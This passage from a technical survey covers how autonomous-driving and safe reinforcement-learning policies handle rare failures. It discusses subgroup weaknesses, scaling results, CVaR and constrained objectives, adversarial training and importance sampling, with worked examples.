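*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that DAgger originally required a person to label each new situation, which limits its scale. Newer methods can use the recorded human path or a simulated expert instead. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used an expert with direct access to the simulator's information about other road users. They found that SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, often came close to collisions when it drove, but its training data contained few such moments. Further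 training on its own driving raised its score on long routes from 22 to 45. Its success rate on a benchmark of unfamiliar situations rose from 55% to 63%, so it still failed in more than a third of them.

Closed-loop training thus corrects errors that a policy makes often enough to encounter in training, but does not automatically correct rarer ones. Gao and colleagues also deliberately pushed the car off course and trained the policy to recover. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without this data, but it did no better on undisturbed turns.

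### A good average with a weak subgroup

Even when errors don't build up, a policy can do well overall but badly in one kind of situation. If that situation makes up a share $w$ of all driving, the failure rate within it can be as high as the overall failure rate divided by $w$, up to 100%.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) estimates the share of driving that involves unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic rules and multimodal language models selected 0.1% of 6.4 million recorded miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, or 0.03% of the total. A policy could fail in all of those miles and still handle 99.97% of its driving correctly.

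A subgroup's low weight in the average only partly explains why a network can score well overall and still fail on that subgroup. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which most waterbirds appeared over water. The classifiers were accurate on average and learned to classify the training pictures of waterbirds over land correctly, but they often misclassified new pictures of that group. Low error on the recorded examples of a rare case therefore doesn't show that a network will handle new ones.

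These experiments had much milder imbalances than driving does. Liu and Feng note that research on imbalanced image data usually deals with ratios of around 100 to 1, while the ratio for dangerous driving events could be a million to one.

In driving, the weak subgroup can be an ordinary manoeuvre such as turning. On one of the three simulators, four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, including their own, completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns of similar length. A widely used overall score barely reflects this difference. On another of the simulators, failed turns accounted for only 8% to 12% of the points two of the models lost, because most scenes there test reactions to inserted traffic.

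Tests restricted to difficult scenes produce much lower scores. NavSafe-∞ contains 280 safety-relevant scenes in 28 categories, according to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026). Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases on this benchmark, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner.

Results on the KITScenes LongTail dataset also show that a typical result can fail to reveal a few very large errors. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six models on the dataset without training them on its scenes. AutoVLA, a model that produces written reasoning, had a median path error of 7.9 and a mean of 22.1, so some of its errors must have been far larger than the median. Alpamayo 1.5 did best, with a median of 2.7 and a mean of 3.3. On the dataset's separate score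 for manoeuvres, most models averaged between 3, the level for ignoring an instruction, and 5, the level for driving at the wrong speed.

All these results come from research models in simulation or on recordings, so they don't give failure rates for commercial fleets. Results also depend on the software that turns a planned path into steering. When Gao and colleagues changed that software in one simulator, their policy completed half as many turns.

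### Equal scores and different behaviour

Policies that behave differently can also get similar test scores. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start. Models with nearly identical scores on ordinary test data performed differently under new conditions, such as on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and objective allow many solutions that an ordinary test cannot distinguish.

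Driving models show a similar pattern. On the second version of NAVSIM, AutoVLA scored 89.2 and garage 88.6. On Odyssey, a simulator that none of the tested models' developers had used, AutoVLA completed 13% of turns and garage 41%, with uncertainty ranges that do not overlap. Unlike the models in the 2020 study, these two differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arbitrary choices. Even so, a buyer who saw only the NAVSIM scores would have considered the two models almost equal.

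The test a developer chooses affects which solution they end up with. Gao and colleagues found that five models completed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator where their developers had trained them or reported results, but only 36% in the other two simulators.

Models can score equally while relying on different clues. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites an imitation-trained planner that drove nearly ten percentage points worse when given more information about its own car's motion. A car that is already slowing usually keeps slowing, so a network can predict a human's braking from the car's motion without learning to react to the obstacle ahead. That shortcut works on recordings, where the human has already started to brake, but fails when the network has to start braking itself.

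### Three kinds of rarity

The word "rare" covers three problems, and an average treats each of them differently.

Some events are rare in real driving, such as a scooter falling into the road ahead, an example from the Waymo dataset. Even a perfectly representative recording of traffic would contain very few of them, so their weight in the average is correct but tiny. A developer can get more examples by recording more driving or by simulating these events.

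Other events are reasonably common in the world but rare in a particular dataset. For example, police officers and road workers direct traffic by hand every day. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA driving dataset covered such long-tail scenes much better than a Waymo dataset, which had few or none. When a dataset underrepresents these events, the training average gives them less weight than their share of real driving. Recording more of the same roads at the same times may not correct this. The near-collisions missing from SimLingo's training data are another example, since they were rare for the careful expert but frequent for the policy.

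A third group of rare cases is missing from both the data and the designers' lists, so it does not affect any average. Any case we can name has already been noticed, but a flock of birds on the road is close to an example. Xu and colleagues explain that NAVSIM's score depends on the position and path of each road user, and that its measure of time to collision is hard to apply to a shapeless flock. Such a benchmark could not properly score a car's response to the birds even if they appeared in a recording. Their own dataset has experts rate three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, so no one has to define the obstacle in advance.

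These categories depend on who is collecting the data, and an event can move between them. The birds, for example, are merely rare once they are in a dataset. The search that found unusual scenes for Waymo used 11 categories, including one for scenes that people selected by hand and one for everything else. Those two broaden the list, but a person or a program still has to flag a scene as unusual before it enters the dataset.

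### Whether better averages also improve rare cases

One objection is that this may matter little in practice. A model that has learned more about how traffic behaves should handle both ordinary and unusual situations better, so developers could reduce rare failures just by improving average performance.

The best evidence for this comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). As training compute grew, the average prediction error fell along a smooth curve. The researchers then tested the models' driving in simulated scenes selected for being interesting and diverse, and the number of failed scenes fell along a similar curve. The study varied scale while keeping the basic design fixed, so it is better evidence than a comparison of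 unrelated models.

Its definition of failure is broad, however. A scene counted as failed if the policy caused a collision, but also if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The total could fall mainly because the models matched human progress more closely, with a smaller change in collisions. The curve also fits better with a constant added:

$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of failed scenes, $C$ is now the amount of computation and $b$ is negative. As computation grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving $K$. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified inputs contribute to the constants they observed, so better data might lower them.

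Even without a constant, such a curve can require a great deal of computation to reach very low failure rates. If each tenfold increase in computation halved the failures, a thousandfold reduction would take about ten such increases, or ten billion times the computation.

Other scaling results depend on the design. In *Alpamayo-R1*, increasing the data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced the average error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but increasing it to 2 million reduced the error only to 0.874. The number of training steps stayed the same, which may have limited the benefit of the extra data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that success rates rose with each doubling of the data. The gains shrank for planners that output a single path, but not for those that model a range of possible paths.

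In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies on up to 80,000 recorded traffic scenes to examine which abilities improve with scale. They used simple classifiers to read predictions about nearby vehicles from the networks' internal activity. With more data, the policies that learned by imitation became much better at representing vehicles that drove straight, but improved less for vehicles that turned or reversed. Collisions fell as the data grew, then levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

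The networks learned to ignore distant traffic, but they didn't reliably pick out the vehicle that was about to hit the car they were driving. In scenes that ended in a collision, the signal for that vehicle became clear only in the last second. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a network's internal prediction, its plan often became safer, which suggests that the late prediction contributed to the failure. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions but showed a similar delay, though this result is less certain because there were so few cases.

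Crashes can even increase when the average improves. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the same kind of lane-keeping model that Gao and colleagues used, compared several training variants. The variant with longer imitation training had the smallest average path error in its group but added the most scenes with a score of zero for an at-fault failure. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, a method for choosing between candidate paths raised Alpamayo 1.5's average score and reduced how often it left the road, but collisions increased slightly. The changes in average score and collision rate were both small.

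The scaling studies support the objection for difficult situations that appear regularly in the data. They offer little evidence about failures that occur once in a million trips, because their tests are far too small to contain any. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that as a policy improves, its remaining failures occur in ever rarer situations, so a fixed set of hard scenes gradually stops revealing them.

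## Training objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

A developer who combines progress and safety in one average has to find an accident penalty that deters recklessness without making training too noisy. Other objectives keep safety separate from reward or give extra weight to bad trips. They can stop training from favouring a reckless policy, but most still need an estimate of how often accidents happen.

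### Four objectives applied to the same trips

Let $R$ be the total reward of a trip and $C$ a separate safety cost, such as the number of moments at which the car is too close to another vehicle. The constrained objective maximises expected return while keeping the average cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

Many algorithms work with its Lagrangian form:

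$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training raises it while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. At any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy is the one with the highest average of $R-\lambda C$. This is the same kind of penalty as in the 2016 argument, except that the algorithm adjusts its size.

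Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of what such a constraint permits. A policy has no cost on 90 of 100 trips and a cost of 100 on each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one trip in ten has a cost of four times the budget. A policy with a cost of 10 on every trip would change $\lambda$ in the same way.

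Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the overall average with the average of a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of trips stays at or below. With 100 trips and $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is simply the average of the ten costliest trips. In the example it is 100, so a budget of 25 on CVaR rules the policy out. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, also give a form that suits training better:

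$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-v,0)\big]\Big\}$$

This is an ordinary average of the cost above a threshold $v$, so training can estimate it from batches. At $v=50$, each of the ten bad trips exceeds the threshold by 50. The average excess over all 100 trips is therefore 5, and the formula gives 50 + 5/0.1 = 100.

A developer can also limit the probability of failure directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a requirement on the whole trip:

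$$P(s_t\in S\ \text{for every step } t)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

$S$ is the set of safe states and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. If a trip counts as a failure when its cost exceeds 25, the example policy has a failure probability of 10%.

Limiting the probability that a trip contains an unsafe step is related to limiting the average cost per trip, but the two are not equivalent. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, keeping the average cost at or below $\delta$ guarantees that at most a share $\delta$ of trips contains an unsafe step. The reverse doesn't hold, because a rare failure can last for hundreds of steps and push the average cost above $\delta$. According to *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting accumulated cost.

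Worst-case optimisation uses no probabilities at all:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ U(\pi,w)$$

$W$ is the set of situations the developer allows, and $U(\pi,w)$ is the policy's reward minus its cost in situation $w$. Training improves the result in the worst of these situations, however unlikely that situation is. In the example, the worst cost is 100.

Now suppose that one trip in a million costs 10,000 instead of 100:

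| Measure | Original trips | With the rare expensive trip |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10.01 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 100 | 100.1 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 10% | 10% |
| Worst cost | 100 | 10,000 |

Only the worst case changes by more than about 0.1%. CVaR approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ nears zero and equals the ordinary average at $\alpha=1$, so in principle a developer can choose any point in between.

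### Safe averages with unsafe tails

Tetteh and Fleming measured the gap between average and tail cost in trained policies. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In its navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for progress and incurs a cost for violations such as entering a hazard. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. The researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

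They tested five standard algorithms, all designed to keep the average cost within the budget. Only one of the three navigation tasks, PointGoal1, has results for all five:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
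| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO was the only algorithm to meet the budget on average, but it earned very little reward, and the cost in its worst tenth was still more than five times the budget. The other four algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, because Lagrangian training of a neural network doesn't guarantee that the constraint will hold. On the other two tasks, the cost in the worst tenth was between 246 and 455. Over all three tasks, it was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

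Perhaps the constraints were just too weak. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tried four stricter designs in 38 training runs:

- A learned function predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the policy pursues reward only where it can.
- The remaining cost budget becomes one of the policy's inputs, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget has run out.
- The Lagrangian multiplier responds to the cost of the worst tenth of recent episodes instead of the average.
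- A network estimates the tail of future costs for each state and action, so that training can penalise risky decisions and leave others alone.

All four designs failed on PointGoal1 in the same way: as the constraint tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the costliest episodes, violations built up over much of the run, so a robot that achieves nothing can evidently still be unsafe. When the researchers tested two of the designs on a second task, PointButton1, returns were near zero and the tail cost was 8 to 17 times the budget.

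Results were very different on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had an average return of 3,255 and a worst-tenth cost of 597. The researchers' algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail of the cost, had a return of 2,868 and a worst-tenth cost of zero. OQ-SAC met the tail budget in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on the other, but it did not meet the budget in any run on four navigation tasks.

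The tail penalty may not explain this success, which seems to have depended more on the task than on the objective. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost was also safe in every run on the two locomotion tasks where the researchers tried it. Standard Lagrangian algorithms also reached safe tails in some single runs when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 episodes of one OQ-SAC policy were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe. One possible reason is that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so any penalty that keeps it away from them also keeps it from its goal.

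They tested this idea by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost reached 397. The run with two hazards doesn't fit this pattern. Its return was slightly negative and its worst-tenth cost was 116, although 94% of its episodes were safe. Each setting had only one training run, and none kept the worst-tenth cost within budget.

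The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Most results come from three training runs or fewer, and each tail estimate uses only ten episodes per run. The robots are also far simpler than cars, with few inputs and a single type of cost. Still, driving probably contains both kinds of task. A car can nearly always obey a speed limit by slowing down, which loses little progress, but it can't turn left across dense traffic without entering the area where collisions happen.

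### Risk-sensitive driving policies

In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019) at General Motors applied CVaR to imitation learning. They trained a network on about 350,000 moments of simulated highway driving by a rule-based expert, most of them on straight road. After ordinary training, they made one more pass through the data, updating the network only on the 10% of each batch with the largest prediction errors. These harder samples included curves and overtaking.

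The extra pass reduced collisions in a racing simulator from 0.83 per 100 miles to none, but made errors on easy samples slightly larger. The tests covered more than 480 miles, in which the earlier rate would have produced about four collisions, so the improvement is probably real. Training the network to estimate its distance from lane markings and other cars had already produced a larger reduction, from 12.7 to 0.83 collisions per 100 miles.

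*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to reinforcement learning, training a policy to cross simulated junctions that have no traffic lights. Five networks predict the range of possible returns for each action, and training favours actions with a good average over the worst quarter of that range. A safety filter outside the policy corrects unsafe actions and becomes stricter when the networks' predictions are uncertain. In the table, a violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen trip is one that ran out of time because the car made too little progress.

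| Policy | Violations | Frozen trips | Successful trips | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which maximises average return | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 |
| CVaR policy without the filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 |
| CVaR policy with the filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 |

Compared with SAC, the CVaR policy without the filter halved violations and drove about 8% more slowly. Part of the reduction in violations probably comes from using several networks, since an ensemble version of SAC had violations on 15.2% of trips. The Lagrangian policy also reduced violations, but it froze far more often and completed slightly fewer trips than SAC.

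The size of the tail matters too. When Li and colleagues optimised the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the worst quarter, the policy became so pessimistic about normal situations that it tended to freeze. Optimising the full average increased violations. Even the best version had a violation on about 4.5% of trips, rising to 7.9% on dense left turns. Its reward function subtracts 50 points for a collision and adds 50 for arriving. By Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation, that penalty is much too lenient for real roads.

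CVaR can also help a finished system choose between possible paths. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing planner's 64 proposed paths and replaces the part that ranks them. The new ranker predicts how each path would turn out under four possible futures and uses these predictions to estimate a distribution of outcomes. It marks a path down if the worst 20% of its outcomes are much worse than its average, or if the four results differ widely.

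On the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5 out of 100, while the progress score fell from 89.1 to 88.7. On a harder set of scenes with synthetic disturbances, the collision score rose from 90.2 to 91.5 and the progress score fell from 70.0 to 68.7. In a closed-loop simulator, the overall driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The car completed less of its route in easy scenes (76.5%, down from 80.9%) but slightly more on average over all scenes.

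These are small losses in progress for a useful gain in safety, but most of the gain came from predicting consequences better. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the ranker one component at a time, starting from a simplified version with a collision score of 98.4. Adding predictions of the future and of the range of outcomes raised the score to 99.3, and the risk-sensitive ranking added the last 0.2 points. Four imagined futures are also very unlikely to include an accident that happens once in a million trips.

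### From the worst tenth to one trip in a million

All these policies use a tail of between 10% and 25%, whereas human drivers are involved in a fatal crash on roughly one ten-mile trip in nine million. Löhr and colleagues give a formula that shows how little CVaR changes the weight of such an event:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[C]\ :\ \frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

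CVaR is the highest average loss under any reweighted distribution of trips $Q$ that makes no trip more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is under the true distribution $P$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a crash that happens on one trip in nine million is therefore weighted as if it happened on at most one trip in 900,000.

The overtaking example shows that this may not be enough to change which policy wins. An accident again costs 1,000, completing the manoeuvre earns 1 and giving up earns 0. The table applies CVaR to the return, as Li and colleagues do, and adds a policy that never overtakes:

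| Policy | Average return | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: completes 99%, crashes once in 100,000 attempts | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| Careful: completes 90%, crashes once in a billion | 0.90 | −0.00001 | −0.0001 |
| Never overtakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging the policies by their worst 10% of attempts favours the bold policy even more strongly than judging them by their average. The careful policy safely gave up in nearly all of its worst 10%, while most of the bold policy's worst 10% are completed overtakes. In the worst 1%, the bold policy's crashes outweigh its progress, but the policy that never overtakes scores best, and the careful policy doesn't win in any column.

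Keeping accidents out of the return and limiting their probability separately solves this particular problem. If the developer maximises average return subject to an accident probability of at most one in 100 million, the limit rules out the bold policy, and the careful policy has a higher return than the one that never overtakes. The developer no longer has to choose a penalty for accidents, but now has to establish during training whether a policy meets the limit.

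A result by Mestres and colleagues gives an idea of how much data this can take. If the estimates are unbiased, their algorithm keeps a policy close to its failure limit throughout training with high probability, provided that each update uses enough simulated trips. One of their conditions on the number of trips $N$ is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2B^2\log(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the estimated failure probability, $\bar\delta$ is the chance that an update's estimates miss their targets, and $B=1$ for an outcome that is simply safe or unsafe. With $\bar\delta=0.05$, an error of one percentage point requires about 88,000 trips per update. An error of one in ten million requires almost 900 trillion. This is a general guarantee, and methods that exploit the rarity of failures need far fewer trips, but they still have to obtain information about the failures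 somehow. Mestres and colleagues demonstrated the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they note that those experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

A smaller CVaR tail has the same shortage of examples. In 100 trips, the worst tenth contains ten trips and the worst hundredth contains one. A tail of one in ten million would need ten million trips to contain a single example. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) describes CVaR estimates this far into the tail as very poor for this reason.

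One reply is to extrapolate from trips that were bad but not catastrophic. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and market crashes, shows that for many distributions the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold $u$ follow a standard shape:

$$P(C-u>y\mid C>u)\ \approx\ \Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ come from the observed trips above the threshold. A larger $\xi$ means extreme outcomes are more common. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this curve to estimate CVaR far beyond the data and trains a neural network on the estimate. The paper tests this method on financial hedging rather than driving. The trained policies behaved much like those trained on ordinary CVaR under normal market conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios.

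A small error in the fitted shape $\xi$ can change the answer several-fold. Suppose that 1% of trips have a cost above 50 and that $\sigma$ is 10. For the worst one trip in a million, the formula in Pérez Mendoza and Godin's paper gives an average cost of about 152 if $\xi$ is 0 and about 771 if $\xi$ is 0.3. The threshold is also hard to choose, because a low one includes trips that don't follow the curve and a high one leaves too few trips to fit it. When no threshold passes a statistical test, Pérez Mendoza and Godin's method uses ordinary CVaR instead.

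For driving, extrapolation also assumes that catastrophes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for tailgating, where the gap to the car ahead shrinks gradually to zero, but much less so for a camera system that fails to detect an overturned lorry, because every trip before the crash may look safe.

Löhr and colleagues propose a different approach for a planner that has never recorded an accident. In their small grid world, a car can take a long safe route or a short one through three hazardous cells. The short route ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. If the data contain only a few visits to those cells, all without a crash, the estimated crash probability is zero. Even the worst outcomes predicted from this estimate include no crash, so a planner that minimises CVaR takes the short route.

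Their planner keeps a set of all the crash probabilities that are still plausible given the data. After $k$ crash-free visits, a probability $p$ stays in the set as long as $(1-p)^k$ is above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, 20 crash-free visits leave probabilities of up to about 14% in the set. The planner plans for the highest of them, takes the long route and never crashes in the experiment.

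This deals with the overconfidence of ordinary CVaR, but it does so by making the policy cautious where data is missing. The grid world always has a safe detour, which a car in the middle of a junction may not have. A driving policy that treated every unfamiliar situation as potentially deadly would stop very often. More data would make it less cautious, and developers can get such data faster through importance sampling, which means simulating rare events more often than they occur and correcting for the difference.

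### Worst cases and vehicles that do not move

Worst-case optimisation avoids the estimation problem by ignoring how probable each case is, but its results depend on which cases the developer includes. If the set includes an oncoming driver who may swerve across the road at any moment, no policy can safely meet traffic on a two-lane road, and staying parked becomes the best choice. If the set excludes such drivers, training does not prepare the policy for them. Glassner and colleagues raised a related concern that minimising the largest error in imitation may make training sensitive to outliers. A single faulty recording could then dominate the training.

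Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, limit the set in a way designed to keep the policy useful. Their objective is, in simplified form,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi,A,b)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |A|\le K,\quad D(\pi,\pi_0)\le\epsilon$$

$A$ is the group of road users that may behave adversarially, $b$ is their behaviour, and $K$ is the maximum size of the group. The $D$ term measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from that of an ordinary planner $\pi_0$, and keeps training from producing a policy that leaves the car stationary. A model trained on recorded traffic generates the adversaries' movements, which keeps them fairly realistic.

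Solving both halves of this problem at once is unstable, so Nie and colleagues first train the adversaries against a fixed planner and then train the planner against fixed adversaries. In the second step they compare it with the ordinary planner under the same attack:

$$\text{regret}=U(\pi_0,A,b)-U(\pi,A,b)$$

If a crash is unavoidable, both planners do equally badly, so the regret is about zero and training can concentrate on attacks that the ordinary planner handles better. This removes much of the incentive to freeze, because a stationary car would have a large regret wherever the ordinary planner gets through safely.

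The policy loses some protection in return. It trains against a few adversaries with plausible movements, in scenes from existing data, and it must stay close to a planner that may have an undiscovered flaw. Nie and colleagues also give extra weight to the tail of the regret rather than considering only its maximum. The choice of scenes and the limits on the adversaries therefore reintroduce judgements about likelihood, although no one has to state that a particular crash happens once in nine million trips.

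## Training on dangerous situations more often than they occur

Tail measures and cost budgets change the training objective but don't supply examples of danger. Developers can train the policy on more dangerous situations by searching recorded driving for them, making simulated road users behave badly, or simulating so much traffic that even uncommon crashes happen many times.

### The curse of rarity

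Liu and Feng call the shortage of dangerous examples the curse of rarity. They described it mathematically, first in a 2022 preprint and then in *Nature Communications* in 2024.

At each step, training averages the parameter changes computed from $n$ samples. Let $X_i$ be the change that sample $i$ implies for one parameter. Suppose that a small fraction $\rho$ of samples is safety-critical, and that the changes from all the others cancel out on average. Training could then use either of two estimates:

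$$\hat\mu_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{crit}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(i)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_B(i)$ is 1 for a critical sample and 0 for any other. Both estimates have the same average, $\mu$, but Liu and Feng prove that the first is much noisier:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu_{\text{all}}]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu_{\text{crit}}]$$

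The proof assumes that the squared size of a change is independent of whether the sample is critical. Critical samples then contribute exactly a share $\rho$ of the average square, and for a single sample

$$\mathrm{Var}[X\mathbb{1}_B]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\ \le\ \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\big)=\rho\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

Suppose a fraction $\rho=10^{-6}$ of samples is critical. Each critical sample implies a change of +1, and each ordinary sample implies +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true average change is one millionth. The variance per sample is about 1 when all samples contribute and about one millionth when only the critical ones contribute. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true average therefore takes 100 trillion samples in the first case and 100 million in the second.

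Only about 100 of those 100 million samples are critical. Ignoring the ordinary samples removes their noise, but a developer who collects data as it comes must still collect about a million samples for each critical one.

The independence assumption is also restrictive. Liu and Feng argue that it holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, and that the problem persists without it. But it fails badly if crashes carry a large penalty. If a critical sample implies a change of 10,000 instead of 1, ignoring the ordinary data only reduces the variance from about 101 to about 100. Nearly all the noise then comes from the crashes, as in Lemma 3 of the 2016 argument.

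Crashes alone are not enough for the set of critical samples. Suppose a car brakes hard in 100 emergencies and avoids a collision in 90 of them. If the training set contains only the ten crashes, a penalty follows hard braking every time, so training would discourage the action that usually works. Liu and Feng therefore include near misses, so that the data also contains rewards for braking that worked. They also note that much of a crash recording may be ordinary driving before the danger arose, which doesn't belong in the critical set.

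### Importance sampling

A simulator can shorten the wait by producing dangerous situations more often. Importance sampling then corrects for the difference. If a situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the simulator, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w(x)\,f(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $f$ is whatever the developer wants to average, such as a crash indicator or a gradient.

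Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one in a million trips. If a simulator includes a sharp cut-in on half of all trips, each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 simulated trips, there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Observing 50 crashes on the road would take about 50 million trips.

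When training uses the weights, cut-ins still count as one trip in 10,000. The gradient is less noisy, but the objective is unchanged, so if it favoured reckless driving before, it still does. Without the weights, a cut-in counts about 10,000 times as much relative to an ordinary trip, much as if the developer had raised the penalty for crashing during a cut-in. The policy may then drive as though half of all trips involved a dangerous cut-in, keeping correspondingly large gaps and low speeds.

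The formula is correct only if the simulator can produce every situation that matters. Suppose the policy also hits overturned lorries on two trips in a million, but the simulator has none. The true crash rate is three in a million, but the estimate settles at one in a million, and more simulation makes the wrong figure look more precise. If overturned lorries appeared on one simulated trip in a billion, the estimate would be correct on average but useless in practice. A run of 10,000 trips would almost certainly contain none, but if it did contain one such crash, the crash's weight of 2,000 would push the estimated crash rate above 20%.

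Complex traffic causes a different failure, because the weight of a scene is the product of the weights of all the random choices in it. Say that each nearby driver brakes hard with probability 0.1 in any second, and that the simulator raises this to 0.2. The average squared weight for one choice is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.2}+\frac{0.9^2}{0.8}=1.0625$$

Ten drivers make 100 choices over ten seconds, which raises the average squared weight to $1.0625^{100}$, or about 429. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 of these scenes estimate an ordinary average about as precisely as 23 unweighted ones. Over a full minute, the average squared weight is about $6\times10^{15}$. Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most testing methods based on importance sampling handle only short scenes with few moving objects. Their own testing method reduces the variance by learning only from safety-critical moments.

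### Searching driving logs for hard cases

Recorded driving is the most direct source of dangerous situations. A program scans the logs for signs of danger, a person or another program checks what it finds, and the developer gives the selected moments extra weight in training.

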